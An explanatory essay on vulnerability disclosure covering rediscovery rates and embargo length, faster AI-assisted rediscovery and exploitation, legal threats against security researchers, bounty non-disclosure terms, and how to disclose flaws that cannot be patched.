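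Neither study directly counts attackers, since criminals don't send duplicate reports to Google. A little evidence comes from the Shadow Brokers, a group that leaked hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency. Herr and colleagues note that somebody else had already been caught using one of the five serious flaws in the leak. They advise scepticism about this 20 per cent figure because nobody outside the agency knows how many other flaws it held.

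### From a yearly rate to an embargo

If the yearly chance of rediscovery is a constant *r*, the chance of rediscovery during an embargo of *d* days is 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*d*/365). The last row of the table uses an invented rate to show the effect of very fast rediscovery.

| Rate of rediscovery | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND, typical year) | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
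| 13.5% a year (implied by RAND's average lifetime) | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 20% a year | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| 50% a month | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |

At any of the yearly rediscovery rates, cutting a deadline from 90 days to 30 prevents a rediscovery in fewer than one case in 25. At a rate of 50 per cent a month, someone else usually finds the vulnerability before a 90-day embargo ends, and does so half the time with a 30-day embargo.

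The rate of rediscovery probably isn't constant. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of second reports came within a month of the first. About 13 per cent of all Android flaws were found again within a month, roughly seven times what a steady 20 per cent a year would give. Flaws patched within a month can only have early duplicates, which exaggerates the pattern. But a new testing tool or a sudden interest in one component can also make discoveries cluster. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other in 2014. If most of the risk comes in the first few weeks, even a 30-day deadline leaves users exposed to much of it.

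### Is it worth finding flaws at all?

Low rates of rediscovery seem to favour long embargoes. In 2004 Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, went further and argued that looking for flaws may do more harm than good if software contains so many that removing one hardly matters. He reasoned that finding and publishing a flaw helps users only if an attacker would otherwise have found it, but publication certainly exposes everyone who is slow to patch. Rescorla searched vulnerability records for signs that the supply of undiscovered flaws was shrinking and found no clear evidence of it.

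When attackers are less likely to rediscover a flaw, an embargo is safer but the patch is less valuable. If Larkmail contains 1,000 flaws and attackers find 50 of them at random each year, they have a 5 per cent chance of finding Ines's flaw in a given year. Her secret is fairly safe, but fixing the flaw achieves very little because attackers will still find about 50 others. If Larkmail contains only 20 flaws and attackers find ten a year, the chance that they find hers rises to 50 per cent, and fixing it removes a twentieth of the flaws they could use.

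Andy Ozment replied in 2005 with evidence that rediscovery was not so rare. Microsoft had credited more than one finder for just under 8 per cent of the flaws in its bulletins between 2002 and 2004. The next year he and Stuart Schechter examined seven and a half years of the free operating system OpenBSD, separating flaws present at the start from those introduced by later code. People reported the old flaws less often over time, which suggests that they were slowly running out. Half of them took at least 2.6 years to come to light.

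Bilge and Dumitras consider the fall in OpenBSD vulnerability reports stronger evidence than Rescorla's, which came from more limited data. It counters his claim that there was no sign of depletion. But OpenBSD's developers were unusually careful, and reports could also have fallen because people lost interest in old code. A vendor that adds new features every month may add flaws as fast as finders remove them.

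### What AI had changed by late 2026

In November 2026 Project Zero and Anthropic both cited faster rediscovery as a reason for shortening their deadlines. Silvanovich writes that a flaw reported now poses a much higher immediate risk to users than one reported a year earlier. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, and that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Neither says how often rediscovery happens. The clearest public example is the PHP flaw that Calif and OpenAI reported on the same day, but both had used OpenAI's models. Such coincidences are also more memorable than flaws with a single finder, so they may make rediscovery seem more common than it is.

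There is good reason to expect the rate of rediscovery to rise, because people who search the same code with the same AI model are likely to find many of the same flaws. Experts with different habits might search more independently. An attacker can run the same model for the price of the computing time and is likely to find many of those flaws too.

The evidence on exploitation is more concrete. RAND's exploit developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a fully working exploit, and finished within a week in almost a third of cases. In 2026, the AI agent that Pu and colleagues tested on Linux fixes averaged 19 minutes per attempt. The times aren't directly comparable, because the agent started from a patch and only had to crash the system, while RAND's developers started from an unpatched flaw and needed a fully working exploit.

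A case from August 2026 suggests that some attackers now respond to a patch within minutes. The maintainers of Cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml, publicly shared a fix for a security flaw so that it could be discussed. Discussion normally takes a few days, and a release follows within a week or two. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps to maintain the library, reported that his website was receiving probes for the flaw "within about ten minutes". Willison (2026), who quotes the account on his blog, concludes that the slightest hint of a bug can now be enough for a coding agent to find it.

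The probes contained percent-encoded traversal sequences. A traversal attack asks a web server for a file outside the folder it is supposed to share, and encoding some of the characters can get the request past a poorly written check. Automated scanners try such requests on websites all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence, and the probes don't show that anyone broke in. But Madhavapeddy knew what traffic his site usually received, and he took the probes as a sign that automated systems were monitoring public code. If he was right, maintainers can no longer count on having a few days to discuss a fix in public before attackers start probing for the flaw.

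The release notes, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, urged users to upgrade as soon as possible and pointed developers who process web paths in their own code to a new function for doing it safely. Those developers had to find and change that code as well as install the new version, which takes much longer than ten minutes.

### Two pressures in opposite directions

Faster rediscovery is a reason to publish sooner. Ines and the company kept the Larkmail flaw secret for 68 days. At RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent a year, the chance that someone else found it in that time was about 1 per cent. At 50 per cent a month, the chance would have been 79 per cent, and administrators would probably have been better off being told in March to switch off attachment indexing.

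Faster exploitation makes publication more dangerous for anyone who can't act at once. Half of Larkmail's administrators had installed the patch by the end of May, 20 days after its release. An attacker who needed 16 days, the average in the honeypot study, would have found nearly half the servers already patched, while one who needed ten minutes would have found almost all forty thousand still vulnerable. The danger is greater before a patch exists, because only administrators who hear about the workaround and can do without the feature are protected.

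Early publication tends to help large organisations with staff on call and to hurt small offices with a server nobody has checked since it was set up. An embargo does the reverse, if it holds. The two groups' interests conflict less once a patch is out, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, but that doesn't settle whether to publish before a patch is available.

The value of an embargo also depends on who the second finder is. In Symantec's data, most secret attackers hit a handful of machines, while the attacks after disclosure hit anyone exposed. An embargo with a 79 per cent chance of failing could still do less harm than publication if the other finder is a spy with three targets. If the other finders are twenty criminal groups using the same model, the embargo protects hardly anyone and mainly keeps administrators from defending themselves.

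### What would settle it

Every large vendor privately holds some of the missing numbers, because it knows how many of its open reports have a duplicate from an unrelated finder and how many days apart the two arrived. Anthropic must have similar data behind its statement that rediscovery is rising. Publishing these figures by month, along with which finders used AI and which model, would show whether the real rediscovery rate is closer to 5 per cent a year or 50 per cent a month. AI companies could also test this themselves by giving several models the same code and counting the flaws that more than one of them finds.

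To learn whether attackers knew about embargoed flaws, researchers would have to repeat Symantec's search on those flaws, because duplicate reports wouldn't show this. Whenever a vendor published a flaw, they would check stored traffic and files for signs of an attack between the first report and the patch. They would need to include the flaws for which they found nothing, since a list of known zero-days can't show how many embargoes succeeded.

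Measuring the harm done by publication requires knowing how many machines were still unpatched when the first attack came and how many of those attackers then got into. The 2003 honeypots and Madhavapeddy's website counted attempts. The number of attempts doesn't measure harm, because a thousand probes against patched servers do none and a single successful attack on a hospital can do a great deal.

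## Legal threats against researchers who report flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw can pressure the vendor by setting a publication date. Some vendors have responded with a lawyer's letter, which can work even when its legal basis is doubtful. A student or tiny company may be unable to afford a court case, and because a conference talk has a fixed date, a threat that deters the researcher for a week can be enough to stop the talk.

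### The laws vendors have used

Most of these threats have relied on four kinds of law. The table applies each to Ines, who found the Larkmail flaw by testing a copy on her own machine.

| Law | What it forbids | When it might apply to Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Computer misuse | Getting into a computer or its data without permission | If she tried her long file name on somebody else's server |
| Anti-circumvention | Bypassing a technical lock on copyrighted material, or supplying tools for doing so | If the company had encrypted Larkmail's code and she broke the encryption to read it |
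| Trade secrets | Obtaining or revealing confidential business information by improper means | If an employee had slipped her the source code |
| Contract | Whatever the parties agreed not to do | If she had accepted a licence that banned taking the program apart |

A vendor can also ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. A judge can grant a temporary one within a day, before the two sides have fully argued the case.

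Computer-misuse law hardly affects Ines, because she attacked only her own computer. If Larkmail had been a hosted service, testing it would have required sending unusual input to the company's machines.

### The SDMI challenge

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and electronics companies, invited the public to break its copy protection. The protection included watermarks, which are signals hidden in a recording that control how a player handles it. According to Slashdot, anyone who wanted the cash prize had to keep the results secret. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues defeated the technology, turned down the money and wrote a paper for a workshop in Pittsburgh.

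On 9 April 2001 Matthew Oppenheim, a senior vice-president of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), wrote to Felten about the planned publication and also sent the letter to Princeton officials and the workshop's organiser (*RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, Oppenheim, 2001). According to Computerworld's *SDMI attempts to quash researcher's findings*, Oppenheim warned that the paper could violate the contest's terms and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US anti-circumvention law. On 26 April Felten told the workshop that the authors would not present their paper.

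The researchers then sued for the right to publish, with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group. The RIAA (2001) promised in a letter to the judge that neither it nor SDMI would sue over the papers, and argued that the court therefore had nothing to decide. Felten's team presented the work at a USENIX conference that August. When the case ended in February 2002, EFF (2002) welcomed the statements from industry and government as recognition that the DMCA could not be used to suppress science. But no court had ruled on that question, so researchers who were threatened later had only those statements to rely on.

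### Hewlett-Packard and SnoSoft

The next such letter came within six months. SnoSoft, a loosely organised group of researchers, had spent more than four months examining Tru64, Hewlett-Packard's version of Unix. One flaw was an unchecked copy into memory in *su*, a program for switching between user accounts. It let anyone with an ordinary account take over the whole machine. Levang (2002) writes in *Hewlett Packard's Troubling Attempt to Use the Digital Millenium Copyright Act* that a SnoSoft researcher posted a link to a working exploit, apparently without asking the others.

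On 29 July 2002, an HP vice-president warned SnoSoft in a letter that it "could be fined up to $500,000 and imprisoned for up to five years". *Security warning draws DMCA threat* (McCullagh, 2002) reported that the letter cited the DMCA and computer-crime law. HP also asked SnoSoft to help remove the exploit from SecurityFocus's website and reserved the right to claim damages for any use of it, according to an excerpt that Aitel passed on.

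The DMCA was an odd choice, since the exploit had nothing to do with copying music or films. HP may have reasoned that *su* controls access to a machine full of copyrighted software, but that theory would make almost any exploit illegal. HP never tested it in court, and on 1 August, three days after the letter, the company said it would not use the DMCA against SnoSoft, as McCullagh reported in *HP backs down on DMCA warning* (2002).

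### Cisco and Michael Lynn

Michael Lynn, who worked for Internet Security Systems (ISS), found a way to take full control of Cisco's routers by exploiting an unchecked copy of data in their operating system. This was a serious problem because Cisco's equipment carried nearly all internet traffic, according to CITP's *ISS Caught in the Middle in Cisco Security Flap*. Lynn planned to explain the technique at the Black Hat conference in July 2005. Cisco persuaded ISS to cancel the talk, and ISS told him to speak about something else. Cisco employees tore his paper out of every printed copy of the proceedings.

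On 27 July Lynn resigned and gave the original talk. eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages* (2005) reports that Cisco and ISS sued him and the conference the same day for copyright infringement, misuse of trade secrets and breach of contract. He settled the next day. The Register's *Settlement reached in Cisco flaw dispute* (2005) reports that he agreed never to repeat the information and had to hand over his materials. Black Hat's organiser dealt with lawyers for another three months, until the companies had wiped the conference's copies and dropped the suit.

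In its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction* (Cisco, 2005), Cisco said it objected to how Lynn and Black Hat had handled the flaw, not to its discovery. Cisco had already fixed the flaw in versions released since April. This supports its claim that it was dealing with the problem, but also suggests that customers could benefit from the talk, because an administrator who thinks a bug can only crash a router has less reason to update quickly.

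### The Boston subway

In 2008 three MIT students, Zack Anderson, R.J. Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, studied how Boston's transit authority, the MBTA, collected fares. They found weaknesses in its paper CharlieTicket, its plastic CharlieCard (which used the MIFARE Classic chip) and the physical security of its stations. They planned to present their findings at the DEF CON hacker conference on Sunday 10 August, in a talk they had advertised with a promise of free subway rides.

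The MBTA sued on Friday. According to the Digital Media Law Project, it asked the court to stop the students from saying publicly that the system's security "has been compromised", and to make them provide enough information to reproduce and repair the flaws. On Saturday a duty judge issued a narrower order that forbade the students to provide information that would help others get around the fare system, and they cancelled the talk.

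The judge relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress aimed at computer intrusion, as Edge (2008) points out in *Injunction lifted against MIT students*. Among other things, the Act forbids sending a program or information that damages a computer, and the MBTA wanted to apply this provision to a talk given to people. On 19 August, after the conference had ended, another judge found the argument unlikely to succeed and lifted the order.

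He also refused the MBTA's request for a five-month injunction. According to EFF, the authority had just admitted that the CharlieTicket system had flaws and estimated that it needed five months to fix them. It was in effect asking the court for an embargo more than three times as long as CERT/CC's 45 days.

### The Modern Solution prosecution

None of the American researchers faced a criminal trial, but a German consultant was tried and convicted. Scherschel reports on the case in *Federal Constitutional Court rejects appeal in Modern Solution case*. The consultant was working for a customer of Modern Solution, whose software connects small online shops to large marketplaces. He found that the software, which anyone could download, contained an unencrypted database password that was the same for every customer. The password gave access to the names, addresses and account details of about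 700,000 shoppers.

Modern Solution was uncooperative, so the consultant told a blogger about the security hole. The company then closed the hole and reported both men to the authorities. Prosecutors dropped the case against the blogger, but in October 2021 the police searched the consultant's home and took all his work equipment.

The local court in Jülich at first refused to try him because the company had not effectively protected the data. The regional court in Aachen overruled it because there had been a password. At the trial in January 2024, prosecutors tried to show that he had decompiled the program, or turned it back into readable code, to get the password. He said he had simply opened the file in a text editor. The judge decided that how he got the password made no difference, convicted him and fined him. Two higher courts upheld the result, and the conviction is final. On 15 September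 2025, the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear his complaint, without giving reasons.

In 2021, Lilith Wittmann found tens of thousands of exposed records in a campaign app belonging to the CDU, a German political party. She gave the party time to fix the flaw before it became public, but the party still reported her to the police, as Rudl (2026) recounts in *Raus aus der Grauzone*. Prosecutors dropped the case because the app had left the data open to anyone. German researchers therefore seem to face less legal risk when a company sets no password than when it leaves one in a public file.

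### The vendors' complaints

Someone who probes a live system without permission may crash it or read private records, and its owner can't easily tell a researcher from a thief. The Modern Solution case partly supports this concern. The consultant took screenshots of shoppers' data, and the Aachen court said he could have avoided liability by stopping as soon as he realised what he was seeing. This is a sensible rule for testers, although a company that has already ignored one report may well dismiss the next without some proof. The concern applies less to the earlier cases, because SDMI had invited Felten to attack its technology, and SnoSoft and Lynn were studying products rather than live systems.

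HP had a better case for saying that publication endangered its customers. SnoSoft itself said, in a statement posted to Politech (2002), that hospitals and the military relied on Tru64, and its researcher had given attackers a finished exploit. The MBTA could complain of short notice. According to a filing in *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson et al*, its official asked the students for a summary of their work within two weeks, by 18 August. He therefore made the request around 4 August, six days before the talk, which was too little time for any transit authority to replace its tickets. The MBTA also claimed that it had asked for the students' slides, but in the same filing the official said he had requested only the summary.

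Vendors also accuse finders of extortion. SnoSoft had offered HP a choice between independent research with full disclosure and a contract with a confidentiality agreement, which a vendor could easily hear as "pay us or we publish". Zetter (2002), in *HP, Bug-Hunters Declare Truce*, blames clashing egos, a perception of greed and badly phrased messages for the dispute. In a clearer case of extortion, two men downloaded data on 57 million Uber passengers and drivers in 2016 and demanded money. They later pleaded guilty to extortion conspiracy. Researchers who publish without asking for money have little in common with these men, but a vendor may not be able to tell the difference from a stranger's email.

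### Whether the threats worked

The threats generally failed to keep the information secret. The website Cryptome had posted Felten's paper before he withdrew it. DEF CON had already given out the students' slides on CD, and the MBTA put more of their material into the public court record, as adamg (2008) noted in *Judge lifts gag order against those MIT students*. After the Lynn settlement, ISS had to pursue websites posting his slides. Hulme (2008), in *MBTA*, concluded that legal restraints on researchers rarely work.

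Famous cases are a poor sample of legal threats against researchers, because reporters can't cover a talk that a threat has prevented. An English injunction delayed a paper on the Megamos car-key chip by two years. In Germany, heise online's *Hacker Paragraph* mentions credible reports of researchers who could not publish flaws, or would not report them to the companies affected, because they feared prosecution.

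In a 2016 survey organised through the NTIA, a US government agency, 60 per cent of researchers said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a vendor on disclosure, but 92 per cent said they generally did coordinate. These figures may understate the deterrent effect, because the survey would have missed people who had given up research altogether.

Fear of legal action also changes who hears about a flaw. Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues report in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (2026) that German volunteers often report flaws through the federal cybersecurity agency or the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, which leaves these organisations with more reports than they can comfortably handle. After the complaint against Wittmann, the club said it would no longer report flaws to the CDU. A frightened finder can also publish anonymously, without warning the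 vendor.

### Promises and exemptions in the United States

Many vendors now publish a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers or report them to the police if they follow the company's rules. In September 2020 CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to adopt disclosure policies with a similar commitment. The promise covers only the systems listed in the policy and binds only the organisation that makes it. If a vendor rents its servers from a cloud company, the cloud company could still sue the researcher, and a prosecutor could still bring charges.

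The DMCA has had an exemption for good-faith security research since October 2016. It lets researchers bypass the locks on software in devices they have lawfully acquired, or on systems whose owner has given permission. The exemption lasts three years at a time, so researchers have to argue for it again before the current one runs out in 2027. It covers bypassing the locks but not supplying tools to others, and it is not a defence under any other law.

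In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith research, which it defined as testing meant to improve security and done in a way meant to avoid harm. Extortion presented as research does not qualify. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also doesn't affect private lawsuits, so it would not have stopped the MBTA from suing. None of these measures would have helped Lynn much once Cisco and his former employer decided to sue, because their claims concerned copyright, trade secrets and contract.

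### Reform in Europe

Under a decree that took effect on 3 April 2026, Portugal's criminal law exempts researchers from punishment for breaking into a system to find flaws if they meet certain conditions. They must not act for economic advantage or violate protected personal data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*. Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* adds that they must report immediately to the national cybersecurity centre. The condition about money may leave bounty hunters unsure whether they are exempt, and the one about personal data could be hard to meet in a case like Modern Solution, where the flaw was exposed personal data.

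Since 2023, Belgium has legally protected researchers who report flaws, but they may not publish a flaw without the national cybersecurity centre's consent. This moves the decision to publish from the vendor to the government, rather than to the researcher.

Germany has discussed reform for years. Its justice ministry (BMJ, 2024) drafted a law to separate security research from criminal hacking, but parliament never passed it. Kipker, in *The new cybercriminal law*, considered the draft a compromise that would have made researchers significantly safer. Critics objected that the police could still have investigated researchers first and applied the exemption afterwards, when their computers might already have been seized. The present government has promised legal certainty, but by August 2026 it had offered only a statement of intent. Petersen and colleagues want the law to depend on the finder's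 intention, and point to Poland, which exempts people who act solely to secure systems. Even the German carmakers' association, whose members are the kind of companies that receive flaw reports, supports reform, according to Elektroniknet's *»White Hat Hacking«*.

Austria's parliament asked the government in January 2026 to evaluate better protection for people who report flaws, but they still risk criminal proceedings, according to Netzpolitischer Abend AT's *77. Netzpolitischer Abend am 22.10.2026* (2026). Britain announced in May 2026 that a new National Security Bill would amend its Computer Misuse Act of 1990 to protect accredited professionals. Experts who spoke to The Record called this "pay to play" and said it could exclude academics, hobbyists and bounty hunters, who find a large share of reported flaws.

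### Paying for silence

A company that sues a researcher gets bad publicity and may lose the case. A bug bounty with a non-disclosure clause can also keep the researcher silent, with less risk to the company, because the researcher agrees to it. SDMI's prize in 2000 had such a clause, and Felten could write his paper partly because he had refused the money. Some modern programmes are private and require researchers to accept confidentiality before taking part. Others are open to everyone but forbid publication without the vendor's permission.

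The safe harbour can also discourage researchers from publishing, because it usually protects only those who follow the programme's rules. Someone who publishes without permission may lose both the protection and the payment. In 2017 Kevin Finisterre reported that the drone maker DJI had exposed keys to its servers, where customers' identity documents were stored. DJI offered him $30,000 with a contract that he thought restricted his speech and gave him no real legal protection. During the negotiations he also received a letter citing the CFAA. He gave up the money and published his account. DJI said its terms were standard and meant to protect confidential data and allow time for a fix.

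That is a fair reason for a temporary restriction, which is an embargo that the finder gets paid for, but not for a permanent one. After the patch is out, a ban on publication mainly protects the vendor's reputation, and if the vendor never writes a patch, the finder can't warn anyone. In an extreme case, Uber paid the two men who had taken its data $100,000 through its bounty programme and had them sign agreements stating falsely that they had taken none. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of helping to cover up the breach.

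Nobody knows how many unpatched flaws nondisclosure agreements conceal, because researchers who sign them can't discuss what they found. In 2019 Jonathan Leitschuh found that a malicious web page could put a Mac user into a Zoom video call with the camera on. Zoom offered him a bounty, but he declined it because the terms would have barred him from publishing even after a fix. He published on 8 July, after his 90-day deadline had passed. Zoom at first defended the hidden web server that made the attack possible, but removed it the next day.

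## What to disclose when a flaw cannot be patched

Zoom could remove its hidden web server in a day because it could send an update to its customers' Macs. The maker of a travel card or a car key usually can't send one. Most disclosure rules cover who should wait for a patch and for how long, so they offer little guidance when no patch is coming.

### Why the patch is missing

What users can do about an unpatched flaw depends on why it has no patch.

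| Problem | Example | What users can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No fix exists | The maker has gone bankrupt and nobody else maintains the product | Switch off a feature, disconnect the product or stop using it |
| The fix is new hardware | The flaw is in a card's chip or a phone's permanent start-up code | Guard the device more closely or replace it |
| A fix exists but can't easily reach devices | Staff have to update each lock in a hotel by hand | Press the owner for the fix and use another lock meanwhile |
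| The flaw is in a shared standard | Thousands of products use the same encryption method | Change methods, once the systems they connect to can do the same |

In September 2022, Lennert Wouters, Ian Carroll and other researchers told the lock maker Dormakaba that they could forge keys to the roughly three million doors fitted with its Saflok hotel locks. They warned the public in March 2024 but withheld the details an attacker would need. By then, after 18 months of private work, hotels had updated or replaced only 36 per cent of the locks.

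When a flaw cannot be patched, the main argument for fixed deadlines no longer applies, because a deadline cannot speed up a patch that nobody can write or deliver. Coordinated disclosure also becomes harder to conclude, since an embargo normally ends when the patch is released. Full disclosure can't force a repair either, but der Mouse's argument for it still applies, because people who know about a flaw may be able to protect themselves. The case for secrecy becomes a little stronger because attackers have no patch to study.

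Project Zero applies the same deadline to hardware as to software. If a vendor replies that it cannot or will not fix a flaw, the team publishes the details and from then on treats the flaw as an ordinary bug. This gives vendors a reason to take reports seriously, but it puts the same pressure on vendors that can't fix a flaw as on those that could but don't want to. Silvanovich advises all vendors to plan for the sudden disclosure of a serious flaw and to include responses other than a patch in that plan.

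### The model without a patch

In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, a flaw that can never be patched has an infinite patch time *τ*, and the patching cost *C*(*τ*) drops out. Disclosure can then reduce losses only by changing what customers do.

Let *a* be the share of customers who can protect themselves as soon as they hear of the flaw, by using a workaround or replacing the product. The others stay exposed until the product wears out at time *R*. As in the earlier example, attackers either already know about the flaw, with probability *q*, or never find it by themselves (so *F* = *q*). The expected loss per customer is

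- *q* *l*(*R*) if the finder says nothing, and
- (1 − *a*) *l*(*R*) if the finder publishes everything at once.

Publication does more good than harm when *a*, the share of customers who can protect themselves, is greater than 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance that attackers already know about the flaw. If that chance is one in ten, more than nine in ten customers must be able to protect themselves.

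The finder can also warn customers without giving details. If *h* is the chance that the warning leads attackers to a flaw they didn't know about, the expected loss is (1 − *a*)[*q* + (1 − *q*)*h*] *l*(*R*). The table applies this formula to Larkmail's forty thousand customers, supposing the company has gone bankrupt, and shows how many organisations would be exposed to attackers on average.

| What the finder does | Half can protect themselves, *q* = 0.1 | 95% can, *q* = 0.1 | Half can, *q* = 0.5 |
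|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 4,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Publishes everything | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Warns without details (*h* = 0) | 2,000 | 200 | 10,000 |

If a warning doesn't help attackers, it is the best choice in every column. In the first column, a warning becomes worse than silence once *h* passes 11 per cent. *h* could easily be higher than that for software that anyone can download and search with an AI model, but it may be much lower for a chip that has to be studied in a laboratory.

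Future buyers strengthen the case for disclosure. Suppose that for every current customer, *b* others will buy the product later unless someone warns them. The loss from silence is then *q*(1 + *b*) *l*(*R*) per current customer, and full publication is better when 1 − *a* is less than *q*(1 + *b*). With *q* = 0.1 and two future buyers per current customer, the share of customers who must be able to protect themselves for publication to be better falls from 90 per cent to 70. The case for publishing a flaw is therefore stronger when the product has just gone on sale than when it is about to be discontinued.

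These thresholds are probably too low, because the model still exaggerates the harm from a single secret attacker.

### What finders held back

| Flaw | What the finders withheld | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIFARE Classic (travel and door cards) | Details of the attacks | 7 months, 2008 | London changed chips, but many buildings kept the old cards |
| Megamos (car keys) | The whole paper, then one sentence | 33 months, 2012–2015 | Newer models were safe, but older cars kept the flaw |
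| BadUSB (USB devices) | Working code | 7 weeks, until another team released its own, 2014 | No general fix |
| Spectre and Meltdown (processors) | Everything | 216 days, 2017–2018 | Workarounds, then redesigned chips |
| checkm8 (iPhones) | Nothing | No delay, 2019 | Newer phones were already safe |
| Cryptography in use | The methods and the names of the algorithms | Still secret in December 2026 | Officials urged a faster switch to new standards |

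### MIFARE Classic and Megamos in court

The Dutch company NXP made the MIFARE Classic, a chip for contactless cards. London's Oyster card and Boston's CharlieCard used it, and it had about 80 per cent of the market, according to EDRi's *Dutch University sued to stop publishing research on chip technology* (2008). NXP had designed the chip's cipher itself and kept it secret, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle. In March 2008 researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen announced that they could break it. They sent their research to NXP for review, as SecureIDNews' *Nohl* (2008) reports. They planned to present it in October, but NXP went to court to stop them.

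NXP's best argument was that some customers couldn't act in time. Out-Law reports the company's view that exploiting the cipher still took considerable expertise but would take little once attack software was available, and that some customers could not change their systems within months. In the model's terms, *a* was small. DutchNews.nl's *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008) reports that an NXP director said the company needed time for extra security measures.

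On 18 July the court in Arnhem refused the injunction, finding that freedom of speech outweighed NXP's commercial interests (SecureIDNews, *Dutch court denies NXP injunction*, 2008). According to *NXP Lawsuit* (2008), the court held that speech could be restricted only in the face of an "urgent and obvious threat to society". It also held that any damage would come from NXP's sale of a faulty chip rather than from the article. Schneier quotes this passage with approval in *Why Being Open about Security Makes Us All Safer in the Long Run* (2008). The ruling assigns blame fairly, but a building manager with ten thousand cards would still have had to decide what to do in October. Transport for London began issuing Oyster cards with a stronger chip around the end of 2009. Many of the hotels in the Saflok case were still using MIFARE Classic cards in 2024.

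An English judge ruled the other way five years later. Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys that lets the engine start. They told the chip's maker in November 2012, nine months before they were due to present their paper at a USENIX conference. Volkswagen, whose group used the chip in many cars, asked the High Court in London for an injunction, and Mr Justice Birss granted it in June 2013.

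Birss acknowledged the value of academic speech but weighed it against the security of millions of cars. He also cared where the researchers had got the secret algorithm. They had extracted it from a locksmith's program on sale online since 2009, and he thought the program's makers had probably obtained it improperly. The Radboud team had worked from NXP's own cards, so the two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Birss was also scathing about the researchers' appeal to responsible disclosure, which he regarded as self-justification.

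The parties eventually settled, and the paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed. The delay probably did little for owners of older cars, who would have needed new keys and new car parts. Anyone who had bought the locksmith's program already had the algorithm, though not the researchers' analysis of it. Volkswagen said that its latest models, such as the current Golf and Passat, resisted the attack. That was useful to buyers, but for two years the injunction had kept them from seeing a paper that listed the models using the chip.

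### BadUSB and checkm8

In August 2014 Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell, of the Berlin firm SR Labs, showed that the controller chip in many USB devices accepts new instructions without checking who wrote them. A reprogrammed memory stick can act as a keyboard and type commands. Nohl and Lell explained the problem, which they called BadUSB, but withheld their code because they saw no practical way to fix devices already in use.

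Adam Caudill and Brandon Wilson reproduced part of the work for one common controller and published their code in late September. Caudill argued that manufacturers would do nothing as long as only well-funded attackers could use the technique. The two later released a fix, but it blocked only some of the ways to reprogram a stick, and owners would have had to install it on each stick themselves.

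Withholding the code therefore delayed its publication by about seven weeks. It is harder to say how much harm publication did. In January 2022 the FBI warned that a criminal group had been posting malicious USB devices to American companies, but these were cheap programmable gadgets built for such uses, so the group hadn't needed the published code. Publication didn't lead to a general repair either. Customers who wanted protection had to block unfamiliar USB devices or buy ones that checked their instructions, and they could already have learned enough from SR Labs' talk to do either.

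On 27 September 2019, a researcher called axi0mX disclosed a flaw in full by releasing checkm8, an exploit for the first code an iPhone runs when it starts. That code is fixed when the chip is made, so Apple could not change it in any phone from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. He said he had found the flaw after Apple fixed a similar one in 2018 in software it could update. Fixing one flaw can therefore lead attackers to another that cannot be patched.

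Immediate publication was easier to defend for checkm8 than for a flaw that worked over the internet. An attacker needed to hold the phone and connect a cable, the effect ended when the phone restarted, and checkm8 did not by itself reveal the passcode. Owners could protect themselves fairly well by using a strong passcode and restarting a phone that had been out of their sight. Publication gave outside researchers a way to examine iPhones, which Apple had not done, and it gave the same ability to companies that extract data from phones for the police. Buyers also benefited from knowing about the flaw, because Apple was still selling the iPhone 8 and had just released an iPad with an affected chip.

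### Seven months for Spectre and Meltdown

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces that a program can measure. Meltdown used these traces to read the operating system's memory, and Spectre used them to make other programs reveal theirs. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the flaws to chip makers on 1 June 2017, and they became public on 3 January 2018.

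This embargo had a clearer purpose than the Megamos injunction. Nobody could replace the world's processors in seven months, but operating system makers could write workarounds, and the Meltdown workaround was ready for many users when the news came out. Much of the other work was less successful. Within three weeks, Intel told customers to stop installing its first processor updates because they made some machines restart unexpectedly.

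The flaws were also becoming harder to keep secret. At least two other groups found Meltdown independently before January, and disclosure came before the planned date of 9 January because outsiders had noticed unusual changes to Linux. Large cloud companies had months to prepare, while many smaller ones and the developers of OpenBSD learned of the flaws with everybody else. Intel later told members of Congress that, because it knew of no attacks, it had not informed the US government's response team before the news leaked.

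CERT/CC's first solution for Spectre was to replace the processor. This was technically correct but unhelpful, because almost every modern processor was vulnerable to some form of Spectre and customers had no safe replacement to buy. CERT/CC soon advised installing updates instead.

### Cryptography in 2026

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures, which show who produced a file and that nobody has altered it. The attack, described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. According to PostQuantum.com, the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so publishing the attack warned potential users without putting existing ones at risk. Cryptographers propose standards years before adopting them partly so that flaws can be found before anyone relies on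 them.

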